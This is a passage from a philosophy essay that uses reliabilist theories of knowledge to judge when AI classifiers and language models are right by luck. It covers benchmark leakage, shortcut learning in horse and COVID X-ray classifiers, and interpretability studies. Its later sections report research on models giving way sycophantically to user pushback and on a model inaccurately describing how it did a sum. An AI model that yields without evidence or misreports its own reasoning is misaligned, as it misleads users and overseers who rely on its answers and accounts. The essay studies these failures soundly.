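Fable 5.1 has a higher accuracy than Fable 5 but the same net score, because it answered more questions and gained about as many errors as right answers. Any given answer is therefore slightly more likely to be true if it comes from the older model. Anthropic describes a similar change in another of its models, Mythos 5.1, which declines to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gives more correct and more incorrect answers. Fable 5.2 did much better on both measures. It was tested on a revised version of the test, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the revision cannot explain the improvement because it removed questions that had become too easy and lowered most models' scores.

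The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, not among all questions. Fable 5.2 answered wrongly on about 57 per cent of the 21 per cent of questions it did not get right. The lowest rate on the revised test was 4 per cent, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The third lowest was 8 per cent, for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. A model that knows little can still get a low rate if it nearly always declines to answer when it does not know the answer.

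Because the net score deducts only one point for a wrong answer, a model gains on average from any answer that is more likely right than wrong, even at 51 per cent. Few reliabilists would set the threshold for justification that low. The figures also don't show how often the models are right in ordinary use, because the questions are harder than most that people ask, and a model that searches the web first is using a different process, which needs its own test.

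### Questions the model has already seen

All these estimates assume that the test questions are new to the system. Suppose that 100 of the 400 questions in the earlier test had leaked into the training text with their answers, and that the model recalled all 100. On the other 300 it got 280 right, or 93.3 per cent, with an interval of about 90.5 to 96 per cent. The leaked questions added nearly two points to the score and made the estimate look more exact than it was.

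A test of factual recall can use facts that appear in the model's training data, because that is where the model was supposed to learn them. But if the test item itself was in the training data, a correct answer no longer indicates how the model would do on similar questions outside the test.

A tester can look for leaks by comparing scores on published questions with scores on private ones. Artificial Analysis has made 600 of its original questions public and kept the rest private. On the revised test, the average net score of 86 models was 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, so publication does not seem to have raised the scores. The comparison would miss a leak that affected both sets equally. Kelly and colleagues guarded against leaks by writing new questions and publishing only about a fifth of them.

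New test material is especially important when the answers to old problems are public. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that exposure to past software vulnerabilities could affect the model's scores on security tests, so the company also used two new tests. A later model may train on discussions of the new questions, so a tester who wants to measure that model needs to write more.

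## Ruling out success by luck

A success rate describes a process, so it can't show whether one success was luck. The woman at the stopped clock used a reliable way of telling the time but was still right by accident. Since the 1960s, philosophers have proposed several conditions meant to exclude such accidents. A judge can use each condition as a test if they know which cases it gets wrong.

### Causes and counterfactuals

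Goldman's causal theory of 1967 rules out Smith's lucky belief but wrongly counts Henry's as knowledge, since a real barn caused it. The theory requires an "appropriate" chain of causes from the fact to the belief. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goldman left the meaning of "appropriate" open and expected scientists to find out which mechanisms reliably lead to true beliefs. Until they do, anyone who uses the theory needs another way to tell which chains are appropriate.

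Robert Nozick asked in 1981 what the believer would have thought if the facts had been different. Oliveira, in *Externalism About Knowledge*, sets out the resulting theory, on which S knows that *p* if and only if

1. *p* is true,
2. S believes that *p*,
3. if *p* weren't true, S wouldn't believe that *p*, and
4. if *p* were true, S would believe that *p*.

Philosophers now call the third condition sensitivity and the fourth adherence. They usually assess such conditionals by looking at the nearest possible worlds, the situations that differ least from the actual one. Suppose a woman reads tea leaves and correctly concludes that the cat is on the mat. Her belief isn't sensitive, because she would have drawn the same conclusion from the leaves if the cat had been elsewhere. Adherence excludes a different kind of luck. A woman who believes it is Friday whenever a certain colleague wears a green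 shirt may be right today, but her belief lacks adherence because he might wear red on another Friday.

Nozick saw that the third condition needs a clause about methods. In his example, a grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill, the family would keep him away and tell her he was fine, so she would still believe he was well. Yet when she sees him, she plainly knows he is well. Nozick therefore asks what she would believe if her grandson were ill and she used the same method, looking at him.

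Even with this clause, sensitivity excludes too much. Ernest Sosa's counterexample is someone who drops a bag of rubbish down a chute and believes it will land in the basement. Surely she knows this, but she would still believe it if the bag were going to snag on the way down. The condition also doesn't help with arithmetic, because there is no possible situation in which 7 × 8 isn't 56.

Its most debated consequence concerns sceptical scenarios. A woman typing at her desk believes that she is typing. This belief is sensitive, because she would notice if she were doing something else. If she is typing, it follows that she isn't a brain in a vat. But her belief that she isn't a brain in a vat is not sensitive, because she would have the same experiences if she were. Nozick accepted that she knows she is typing but doesn't know she isn't a brain in a vat. Many philosophers find it hard to believe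 that someone can know a fact and see what follows from it, yet not know what follows.

### Could the belief easily have been false?

Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard proposed safety instead. On Pritchard's 2005 version, a belief that *p* is safe if and only if *p* is true in the actual world and in every relevantly nearby world where the person believes it by the same method. Safety and sensitivity can give different results, although each sounds like the contrapositive of the other. If the ordinary picture of the world is right, the vat is a very distant possibility, so the typist's belief that she isn't in one is safe. The belief about the rubbish is also safe if the chute is an ordinary one. Henry's belief is unsafe because he could easily have pointed to a façade. The belief about the stopped clock is also unsafe, because the clock would have shown the same time a minute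 later.

It is hard to decide how many nearby worlds may contain an error before a belief counts as unsafe. Most people say that the holder of a lottery ticket doesn't know it will lose, even at odds of ten million to one. The safety condition gives the same verdict only if a single nearby world in which the ticket wins is enough to make the belief unsafe. John Greco objected that such a strict standard would also make the belief about the rubbish unsafe, since bags do sometimes snag. Pritchard replied that there are no nearby snags in the case as Sosa described it, and that if there were, perhaps the person wouldn't know. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the verdict depend on the inside of the chute. In a harder example from Oliveira, most people would say they know they won't be able to pay off the mortgage next month. This implies that they won't win the lottery, which they don't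 claim to know.

Safety can also be too easy to satisfy. Imagine a language model that answers "Rome" whenever someone asks for a capital city. Its answer about Italy counts as safe, because Rome is Italy's capital in every nearby world. Williamson's wording handles this case better, since it requires that one could not easily have been wrong "in a similar case". A question about France is a similar case, and the model gets it wrong. The same wording handles the case of Nelson, whose theorem couldn't have been false but whose muddled reasoning could easily have led him to a different, false conclusion.

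### Ability and proper function

Sosa's later theory starts with the example of an archer. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits because of the skill. If a gust blows a skilful shot off course and a second gust blows it back to the target, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. On this theory, a belief is knowledge when it is apt, meaning that it is true because of the believer's ability. Greco holds a similar view, in which the success must be creditable to a stable trait of the person.

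This explains the stopped clock quite well, since the woman's belief was true by coincidence, not through her ability. Henry's case is harder because he saw a real barn with good eyes, so his belief seems apt. Sosa accepted that Henry has "animal" knowledge and denied him only "reflective" knowledge, which also requires a view of how one's belief came about. Readers who think Henry doesn't know he saw a barn will think this is wrong. Jennifer Lackey found the opposite problem, a case of knowledge that the account seems to rule out. A visitor to Chicago asks a passer-by for directions and comes to know the way, but most of the credit for getting it right belongs to the passer-by.

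Alvin Plantinga's case against simple reliabilism is a brain lesion that makes its victim believe she has a brain lesion. The process can't go wrong, yet the belief hardly seems to be knowledge. Plantinga therefore requires that

- the faculties that produce the belief are working properly,
- they are in an environment like the one for which they were designed,
- the relevant part of their design plan aims at true beliefs, and
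- the plan is a good one, so that beliefs formed according to it in such an environment are probably true.

Ruth Millikan had already given a version without a designer. For her, an organ's proper functions are the effects that helped its ancestors survive or multiply. A heart's function is to pump blood, and the function of some belief-forming mechanisms is to produce true beliefs.

Greco takes his counterexamples to Plantinga from the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who described autistic twins with extraordinary mathematical abilities and a man whose illness made his childhood memories more vivid. These people's faculties may not be working as they should, but the faculties still seem to give them knowledge. Donald Davidson's Swampman, a duplicate of a man that lightning forms by chance in a swamp, is a problem for Millikan's version. Swampman would see as well as anybody, but on Millikan's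 account his eyes would have no function because they have no history.

### Did the model just happen to say "Rome"?

A language model that gives Rome as the capital of Italy passes the causal test fairly easily. People wrote that Rome is the capital because it is, and training on their writing made the model likely to give that answer.

Sensitivity is harder to apply. Florence was Italy's capital from 1865 to 1871. If the government had stayed there, the training text would have been different and the model would now say "Florence". If the capital had moved last week, after training, the model would still say "Rome". Whether the model's answer is sensitive depends on which of these worlds is nearer to the actual one. David Lewis's account of such conditionals keeps the past as it was until shortly before the supposed change, which favours the world with the recent move. But Italy's constitution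 names Rome as the capital, so a move would take a long public process, and a sudden one is a remote possibility. A model that looks the answer up before replying uses a different method, and the recent move would matter much less because the model could find the new answer.

Safety gives a clearer result. A good model's answer that Rome is the capital of Italy is safe, because Rome is still the capital in the nearby worlds and the model is also right about similar countries. But a model asked to name a mayor two years after its training data end may name someone who happens to still be in office. That answer is correct but unsafe, because it could easily have been wrong.

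People are in much the same position. Someone back from a week in the mountains still knows the capital of Italy, even though she wouldn't have heard if it had changed that week. If sensitivity implies that she doesn't know it, that is a reason to prefer safety for stable facts like this one.

### Right about the horse because of the label

Researchers have found classifiers that succeed by using shortcuts, which are rules that work on the available data because of a correlation with no real bearing on the task. This is also called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was responding to subtle expressions on the questioners' faces and couldn't answer when he didn't see a face.

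The best-known example in image recognition also involves horses. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network and the other used an older technique called Fisher vectors. Their scores for horses were nearly the same, 81.60 per cent for the network and 80.45 for the older classifier. (The measure is average precision, which combines precision and recall over all possible cut-offs.)

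To see what each classifier was using, Lapuschkin and colleagues divided its output among the pixels of the picture. If *f(x)* is the score for "horse" and *Rₚ* is the share that goes to pixel *p*, then

Σ *Rₚ* = *f(x)*.

The method works backwards through the calculation, dividing each part's share of the result among its inputs. For the network, the largest shares went to the horse and rider. For the Fisher classifier, they often went to the lower left corner, where a small tag gave the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed the tags when the collection became a benchmark.

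Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher classifier no longer recognised a horse, but the network was practically unaffected. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher classifier changed its answer to "horse".

These two edits test different conditions. Removing the tag leaves the horse in the picture, so the classifier's failure shows a lack of adherence. Adding the tag to the car picture shows that the method can produce the belief when it is false, which is the concern of sensitivity and safety. But whether the car picture is a *nearby* possibility depends on where pictures come from. If only horse photographs ever had the tag, the nearest picture without a horse would have no tag either, and the classifier would get it right. Within the collection, a label based on the tag might therefore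 count as safe. It is much less likely to be safe where anyone can put text in the corner of a photograph.

The causal theory does badly here. Presumably the horse pictures have the tag because their source supplied pictures of horses, so a chain of causes runs from the horse through the tag to the label, and only the theory's word "appropriate" could exclude it. The ability theory does better, since the correct label doesn't come from an ability to recognise horses. But when Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the classifier's reasons automatically, they found that it used the horse and rider for some pictures, hurdles for others, and the tag for the rest, so a judge would have to look at the particular picture.

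### COVID-19 and the corners of X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with great accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what they had learned. In their first dataset, all 408 COVID pictures came from a collection of images taken from journal figures and websites, while the 112,120 pictures without COVID came from a single American hospital. Any difference between the two sources, medical or not, would help a network label the pictures correctly. The second dataset looked safer because both kinds of picture came from the same region of Spain.

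They tested each network on held-out pictures from its own dataset and then on the other dataset. They measured AUC, the chance that the network scores a random COVID picture higher than a random picture without COVID. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test in which a network had to distinguish COVID-19 from other kinds of pneumonia.

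| Networks | AUC on new pictures from the same sources | AUC on pictures from other sources |
|---|---|---|
| DeGrave and colleagues, one network for each dataset | above 0.99 for both | 0.70 and 0.76 |
| Ben Ahmed and colleagues, COVID pictures from Germany, others from the US | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Ben Ahmed and colleagues, all pictures from one Spanish region | 0.96 | 0.63 |

The score of 0.38 is worse than guessing, so that network tended to rank pictures from other hospitals the wrong way round. Ben Ahmed and colleagues had cropped the pictures to the lungs to remove letters and arrows, so visible markings can't be the whole explanation. Zhang, Griner and colleagues showed in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) that an X-ray's contrast and sharpness, which depend on the equipment and its settings, can also work as shortcuts.

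A drop in performance at new hospitals doesn't by itself show that a network used a shortcut, because real signs of disease might also look different there. DeGrave and colleagues tried using simpler networks and counting a picture as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID in it, but the drop remained. They then looked for the features responsible. Maps of the most influential pixels sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the picture and the small markers that show which side of the body is which. A second network, trained to turn pictures without COVID into convincing COVID pictures and back again, altered the lungs but also frequently added or removed markers.

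Finally, they edited the X-rays by hand. In one pair, they swapped the side markers between a COVID picture and a healthy one. The network's estimated probability of COVID rose from about one in a million to roughly 50 per cent for the healthy patient. For the COVID patient, it fell only slightly and stayed above 98 per cent. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving the shoulders in a healthy picture up to the top corners, where they tended to be in the COVID pictures, also raised the estimated probability of COVID.

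Swapping the marker is close to a direct test of safety, since a technician could easily have used a different one. It is a better guide to safety than the number of altered pixels. Vandenburgh (2023) applies the safety condition to this case in *Machine Learning and Knowledge* and points out that moving a patient a few centimetres changes many pixels but very little in the world. Conversely, if a hacker replaced a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a sick patient's, the pixels would be identical but the two situations would be very different.

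A shortcut can also work at a new hospital. If men had COVID more often than women at both hospitals, a network could do fairly well at both by identifying the patient's sex from the X-ray. Good performance elsewhere therefore doesn't prove that a network detects the disease. Vandenburgh compares such successes to a legal puzzle about a bus accident. If one company runs 80 per cent of the buses in town, blaming it will be right 80 per cent of the time, but nobody can know from that figure alone that its bus was involved. Similarly, a network that relies on sex would have given a man the same label if he had been healthy.

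In another of Vandenburgh's examples, a detector relies on a shortcut that can't tell SARS from COVID. Its answers may be safe in a hospital where SARS is very rare. Where SARS is common, even its correct COVID labels aren't safe, because it could easily have given the same label to a patient with SARS. This is Henry's problem again, and examining the network alone can't solve it.

### Recall, shortcut or calculation in a language model

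A language model may give the same right answer because it recalls a stored fact, because an irrelevant cue happens to point to it, or because it works the answer out. To tell such explanations apart, *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) chooses interventions for which they predict different outputs.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study by Anthropic, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found internal features that represented Texas, and when they replaced these with the features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had relied only on a direct link between Dallas and Austin, learned because the two often occur together in text, the replacement would not have affected its answer. The result supports the claim that the model was right because it combined two facts,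 as the ability theory requires. It is weaker evidence of sensitivity, since the researchers changed the model's representation of the state and not the facts about Texas.

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, tried to separate recall from reasoning by switching off parts of a Qwen model. Switching off the parts linked to recall lowered factual accuracy by 15 per cent and hardly changed reasoning. Switching off the parts linked to reasoning lowered performance on reasoning puzzles by 14 per cent, again with little effect on factual recall. There were only 30 questions of each kind, so each drop amounts to four or five answers at most, and it would be risky to judge a single answer on the basis of these results.

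One can test whether a correct calculation was luck by interfering with the written reasoning. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used 100 addition problems and made a model give its answer before or after it had finished its reasoning. One version of the model got 19 per cent right with two-thirds of its own reasoning and 89 per cent with all of it. This suggests that the reasoning contributed to the answers rather than being added to sums the model had already recalled. The method is a useful substitute for the sensitivity test, which is uninformative about arithmetic. Some other interventions in the same study, on the network's internal activity, gave no clear result, but that doesn't show that the information is missing.

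An irrelevant cue can also affect a model without making its answers lucky. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a Qwen model became less confident about physics problems when the wording contained a misleading cue. Most of the effect came from one attention head, a component that carries information from one part of the text to another. Switching off four heads, including that one, more than reversed the loss of confidence but barely changed accuracy on other problems, which went from 70.0 to 71.3 per cent.

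Vandenburgh has a miniature example of the same kind. A program has to report whether *x* is 0 or 1. It calculates

*z* = *x* + 0.3*xy*,

where *y* is also 0 or 1 and has nothing to do with the question, and it reports 1 if *z* is above 0.5. When *x* is 1, *y* changes *z* from 1 to 1.3, so an examination of the program would find that it uses an irrelevant feature. But its answer is always right. Finding such a feature is a reason to test whether it can change the answer, and the test may show that it can't.

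A wrong explanation also doesn't prove that a success was lucky. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) argues that when an AI system acts correctly but explains its action wrongly, its success is luck in Pritchard's sense and not an apt performance in Sosa's. That is sometimes true, but Geraldine might explain badly how she shoots baskets and still succeed through skill. A bad explanation counts against reflective knowledge. Finding out whether the answer itself was lucky requires changing the input or intervening on the system's internals.

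### Whose ability, and whose function?

If a model answers "Rome" because of an ability, the ability may not be the model's own. Other people established the fact and wrote it down, and developers designed the training. The model is a bit like Lackey's visitor to Chicago, who did little to find the way. If the visitor still knows the way, a model's reliance on others isn't enough to show that it lacks knowledge. How much credit the model deserves also depends on the answer. Most of the credit for a sentence that appears thousands of times in the training text belongs to the writers, but the model deserves much more for a long calculation with new numbers, because nobody had written that answer down.

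A similar question is whether parts of a trained network can have functions. Natural selection gives hearts the function of pumping blood because pumping blood explains why hearts still exist. Training keeps a change to a network's weights because the change lowered the loss, which seems to be the same kind of explanation. Selection works on a population whose members reproduce, while gradient descent adjusts one network step by step. But developers also train many versions, discard most and copy the best, which is fairly close to selection. Dretske also thought that learning could give an internal structure the function of carrying information. So there seems to be no good reason to reserve functions for things that evolved.

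The function that training gives a network is less clear. Training keeps a classifier's weights because they reproduce the labels in the data, and a language model's because they predict text or earn a reward. If the labels and text are mostly true, training may have kept the weights partly because they produce truths. But a network trained on data that isn't mostly true could perform its function perfectly and still produce falsehoods.

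The horse classifier shows how much the choice of theory matters. Responding to the tag lowered the loss, so on a view like Millikan's, using the tag may be what that part of the classifier is for, much as some birds recognise their mates by beak colour. On a view like Plantinga's, its function depends on the design plan, and the makers wanted a program that recognises horses. Plantinga meant the plan to come from God, but a classifier has human designers. Their plan fixed the training procedure and the goal, though, and left the method open. It seems fairest to say that the classifier did what its training shaped it to do but not what its makers intended, and that a judge who cares about horses should go by what the makers intended.

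### Is knowledge worth more than a true belief?

All these tests assume that it matters whether a right answer was lucky. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates points out that a man with a true opinion about the road to Larissa will get there just as well as a man who knows the way. Linda Zagzebski turned this into an objection to reliabilism in 2003. She argued that a good cup of espresso tastes no better for having come from a reliable machine. Likewise, if truth is what we want from a belief, a true belief should be no better for having come from a reliable process. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the objection applies equally to any other theory that values justification only as a means to truth.

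Wayne Riggs answered that the extra value lies in the credit due to the person. Sosa and Greco can give a similar answer, since they consider knowledge an achievement, and people value achievements more than lucky successes. This is plausible for a scientist who has worked on a problem for years, but it is harder to see why a hospital should care whether its X-ray software deserves credit.

Goldman and Erik Olsson gave an answer in 2009 that suits machines better. Suppose two drivers on the way to Larissa both take the correct turning at a fork, one by following a navigation system that is right 95 per cent of the time and the other by tossing a coin. Their beliefs about that fork are equally true, but at the next fork the first driver has a 95 per cent chance of being right and the second has a 50 per cent chance. Reaching a true belief by a reliable process makes further true beliefs more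 likely, provided the same process remains available and similar questions come up again.

This explains why reliability is worth having, but not fully why luck matters. The woman at the stopped clock will probably be right the next time she reads a clock, because most clocks work, but she still didn't know the time. Plato's answer may help a little more. Socrates says that true opinions tend to run away until reasoning ties them down. A true belief that depends on a marker in the corner of an X-ray can disappear when a technician changes the marker, even though the patient is just as ill. A belief that depends on the lungs is more likely to last. This is an advantage of adherence in particular, and it matters only while the belief is still needed. If someone asks a question once and never acts on the answer again, a lucky true answer may be worth as much as knowledge.

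## Looking for reasons to doubt, and whether the system can see them

In 1980, Laurence BonJour objected to reliabilism with the case of Norman, a clairvoyant whose hunches are always right but who has no evidence for or against his having such a power. One day Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City. No image or voice accompanies the belief. It comes from a perfectly reliable process and isn't true by luck, yet BonJour thinks Norman isn't justified in holding it.

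As Beddor sets out BonJour's argument, if Norman thinks he is clairvoyant, that belief is irrational because he has no reason for it, and any belief he bases on it is irrational too. If he doesn't think he is clairvoyant, then as far as he can tell he has no way of knowing where the President is, so he ought to treat his thought about it as a hunch and drop it.

Keith Lehrer described a similar case in 1990. A surgeon secretly implants a device in Mr Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and puts accurate thoughts about it into his mind. Truetemp is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, but he never checks a thermometer. He correctly accepts that it is 104 degrees. Lehrer says Truetemp surely doesn't know this.

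The internalist argument is strongest when it leaves aside the strangeness of these powers. Plenty of people have stray convictions, most of which are worthless, and Norman can't tell his apart from theirs. He doesn't know that he is reliable, so his reliability can't help him decide what to believe. BonJour later retold the case with a clairvoyant named Amanda, and called her irresponsible for accepting beliefs whose origin "can only be a total mystery to her" (quoted in Nagel 2012, *Knowledge and Reliability*).

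This standard may exclude too much. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a chicken-sexer who can reliably tell male chicks from female ones but has no idea how she does it. Many people would say she knows which chicks are male, and that small children know what they see. An internalist can reply that a working chicken-sexer has normally had her results checked, so she has evidence of her success that Norman lacks. That reply is harder to make for small children.

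Like Norman, an image classifier has no information about its own reliability. But it has to return a label, so it makes little sense to call it irresponsible for doing so. BonJour's complaint has more force against a language model, which can answer "I don't know."

### Explaining the verdict on Norman

Goldman agreed that Norman and Truetemp seem to lack knowledge, but he attributed this to how people judge such cases. He suggested that people build mental lists of good and bad processes from experience, then judge a belief by comparing how it was formed with the processes on those lists. Clairvoyance sounds like extra-sensory perception, which is on most people's bad list, so they reject Norman's belief even after hearing that he is always right. Nagel objects that Truetemp's implant isn't much like anything on the bad list, so it is unclear why people react against it instead of having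 no opinion.

Goldman's account is plausible for machines. Someone who thinks of a language model as an encyclopedia will probably say that it knows the capital of Italy, while someone who thinks of it as predictive text will probably deny it. But the lists explain only what people say. In 1988 Goldman distinguished strong justification, which requires a process that is in fact reliable, from weak justification, which requires one that the believer's community considers reliable. A new diagnostic network could have strong justification for years before doctors considered it reliable.

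Jack Lyons looks at where the ability came from. He holds that a belief not inferred from other beliefs is justified only if it comes from a "primal system". Such a system develops through both learning and inborn constraints, and the believer cannot observe its reasoning by introspection. Vision qualifies, but Truetemp's implant does not. Lyons thinks readers imagine a similarly abrupt origin for Norman's power, such as radioactive waste. Beddor replies with Noramoon, who belongs to a species with evolved clairvoyance but was born without it. An hour after her birth, radioactive waste happens to give her a better version of the ability than her relatives have. Beddor is inclined to say her beliefs are just as justified as theirs.

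A trained classifier is quite close to a primal system, since designers fix its architecture, training sets its weights, and the network cannot inspect its own calculations. Engineers can also change a stored fact by altering a few weights directly, which is more like Truetemp's operation. Suppose they updated a model's answer about a newly elected mayor in this way, and the new answer held up under rewording and in related questions. The edit would then seem a poor reason to reject the answer, although an odd origin does justify testing a system more thoroughly.

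Nagel denies that Truetemp's belief is reliably formed. The implant makes him think of a temperature, and he then accepts the thought without reflection, although it puzzles him. Accepting puzzling thoughts without reflection is a bad method, even if these ones happen to be accurate. But Lehrer wrote that the implant also causes the acceptance, so one could reply that Truetemp would accept only accurate thoughts. When a language model answers from an accurate database, testers can plant false entries to see whether it accepts only accurate ones. If it repeats absurd entries as readily as true ones, its accuracy is due entirely to the database.

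Goldman's other reply, from 1986, is that Norman has a defeater, a reason to doubt his belief. He ought to reason that if he were clairvoyant, he would have noticed by now, because he would have had inexplicable beliefs that turned out to be true. Beddor tests this with Baby Norman, who believes through clairvoyance that his father is in the kitchen. The baby has had no time to gather evidence against clairvoyance, and his belief seems more acceptable than the adult's. Goldman's reply is the most convincing of the four because it explains this difference.

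A classifier stays in Baby Norman's position because it never learns anything about classifiers. A language model has usually been trained on a lot of text about language models inventing birthdays and quotations, so when it produces the birthday of someone obscure, it has information that should make it doubt the answer.

### Animal and reflective knowledge

Sosa's distinction between animal and reflective knowledge allows a compromise. Norman could have animal knowledge, which requires a true belief that comes from an ability, but he lacks reflective knowledge because he has no sound view of how he came to his belief. Hila (2024) similarly argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that language models reliably pass on information whose grounds people have already established, but have no reflective justification for it. Hila also holds that only reflective justification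 produces knowledge, a claim that a reliabilist would deny.

Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that worked out the capital of Texas, supports part of this. When the model added 36 and 59, some of its internal features estimated the rough size of the sum while others computed the last digit. It answered correctly, but when asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one, which it hadn't used. People misdescribe their own thinking too, so this doesn't separate models from people as sharply as Hila suggests. A model that writes a program, runs tests and corrects the failures has at least some grounds for its view of why the program works.

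### The red vase

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of defeat in which another Alice sees a red vase in good light and believes it is red. A friend tells her that the vase is white and that red lamps are shining on it. If Alice ignores the warning, her belief is no longer justified, even if the friend is mistaken. This is awkward for reliabilism, because her eyes and the light are as good as before.

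Graham and Lyons's *The Structure of Defeat* builds on John Pollock's division of defeaters into two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to think the grounds for it are inadequate. In the friend's remark, "it's white" rebuts Alice's belief and "there are red lamps" undercuts it.

One reliabilist answer is that Alice's process has changed from seeing to seeing while ignoring a warning, which is less reliable. Beddor (2015), in *Process Reliabilism's Troubles with Defeat*, objects that people would still say she used her eyes. And if she dismisses the friend completely, the warning may not affect what she thinks, so a theory that classifies processes by their causes would also leave the warning out.

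Goldman had already offered a separate rule in 1979. A belief is defeated if the believer has another reliable process available and would not have held the belief had she used that process as well. Alice, for example, could have trusted her friend. Goldman counted processes such as recalling evidence and thinking through what it implies as available, but not gathering more evidence. If gathering evidence counted, a belief would be defeated whenever the believer could have consulted an expert who disagreed with it.

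Beddor argues that the rule implies defeaters where there are none. In his example, Harry sees a tree. Harry is also excellent at predicting what advice Peter Unger, a thorough sceptic by 1975, would give in any situation, and he would follow that advice if he thought of it. Unger would tell him to suspend judgement about the tree. Harry therefore has a reliable process available that would end his belief, but he isn't thinking about Unger and has no reason to doubt his eyes.

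The rule also misses real defeaters. Suppose Masha tells Clarence that her department will be hiring in the autumn. Later Victor, the head of the department, tells him that the department has cancelled the search. Clarence hates Victor so much that he can't believe anything Victor says. The news still defeats Clarence's belief that the department will be hiring, but no process he can use would make him give that belief up.

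Graham and Lyons accept that the rule fails, and say it does so because it depends on what the believer *would* have thought. They consider instead what an available process would give the believer warrant to think. A process can deliver a result that the person doesn't believe. For example, someone looking at a familiar illusion still sees two lines as unequal while knowing they are equal. Similarly, Clarence's ordinary understanding of testimony could deliver Victor's news even though his hatred stops him from believing it.

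They also allow that availability comes in degrees. Chuck believes he has never owned a weapon, but his parents once gave him throwing stars for his birthday. His belief loses much of its justification if he would remember them after thinking for three seconds, but little if he would remember them only after long concentration and a few ninja films.

Defeaters can themselves be defeated. In another of Beddor's examples, a museum guide tells a visitor that a sculpture that looks red is actually white but lit by red light. The curator then says that the guide is thinking of a different exhibit. Under Goldman's rule, the visitor's belief is still defeated, because trusting the guide remains an available and generally reliable process. Beddor treats the inputs to reliable processes as reasons and uses a procedure from Pollock to work out which reasons survive. Every reason is in at the first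 level, and at each later level a reason is in only if no reason that was in at the previous level defeats it.

| Reason | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sculpture looks red | In | Out | In |
| The guide's warning | In | Out | Out |
| The curator's correction | In | In | In |

The visitor's original reason stands in the end, so the belief is justified again. Not everyone accepts that reliabilism needs this kind of account of defeat. *Reliabilism and Defeat* notes that some epistemologists have concluded that defeat is impossible, or at least less common than people assume.

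### Defeaters for a classifier and a language model

Suppose someone photographs a white church under red floodlights and a classifier labels it "barn". A second photograph, taken in daylight, would rebut the label, and a report about the floodlights would undercut it. The classifier can't use either, because its only input is the pixels of one picture. Under Goldman's rule, nothing would ever defeat its label, because it has no other process available. The label still isn't safe to accept on that basis, so the judge should look for defeaters in the wider setup around the classifier, which might include a monitor that checks for unusual lighting or a person who can override the label.

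A language model can take in both kinds of defeater as text. A newer document that names a different mayor rebuts its answer, and a notice that its source has been withdrawn undercuts it. The museum example suggests a way to test whether a model responds properly:

1. Ask a question and record the answer and the model's confidence.
2. Add a relevant warning about the source. Confidence should fall.
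3. In a fresh conversation, add an irrelevant remark of the same length and tone. Confidence should stay the same.
4. In another, add the warning and then a good reason to disregard it. Confidence should recover.

A model that always backs down will pass the second step and fail the third. One that never backs down will do the reverse.

### Answers withdrawn under pressure

Researchers have mostly tested what happens when a user pushes back. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) gave ten language models classification tasks, then challenged their answers without giving any new facts about the questions. The models changed their answers 46 per cent of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by an average of 17 per cent between the first answer and the last. These models are old now, but the design is still a useful way to check whether a model changes its answer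 without new evidence.

*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested three later models on mathematics and medical advice, and counted 58 per cent of cases as sycophantic, meaning that the model gave way to the user. In about 44 per cent of all cases the model moved from a wrong answer to a right one, and in about 15 per cent from a right answer to a wrong one. The total overstates the problem, because a model should change its answer when a user gives a good argument for the correct one.

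Even a bare objection can be evidence. Suppose a model is right 90 per cent of the time, and users object to 80 per cent of its wrong answers and 10 per cent of its right ones. Then the chance that an answer is right, given an objection, is

(0.9 × 0.1) ÷ (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 53 per cent.

Such a model would be right to become much less confident. But if a tester objects to every answer, the objection carries no information, and the chance that the answer is right stays at 90 per cent. A model can't always tell which situation it is in, but it can look in what the user says for a reason to doubt its answer. It should not replace an answer it has just checked with one that nobody has supported.

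In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models*, Kumaran and colleagues (2025) separated two influences on this behaviour. A model answered a question with two options, then received advice from another model, along with that adviser's stated accuracy. The researchers sometimes showed the model its first answer and sometimes hid it. Models kept their first choice more often when they could see it, but they also gave opposing advice much more weight than supporting advice. The same model can therefore hold to its answer too strongly and still give in too easily to criticism, and a single rate of changed answers won't reveal either fault.

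Graham and Lyons, writing about people, reject the view that any doubt defeats a belief, even a doubt that comes from wishful thinking or a brain tumour. By the same reasoning, a model that withdraws a well-founded answer under groundless pressure has given up a justified answer without a defeater.

### Roxanne's fuel gauge

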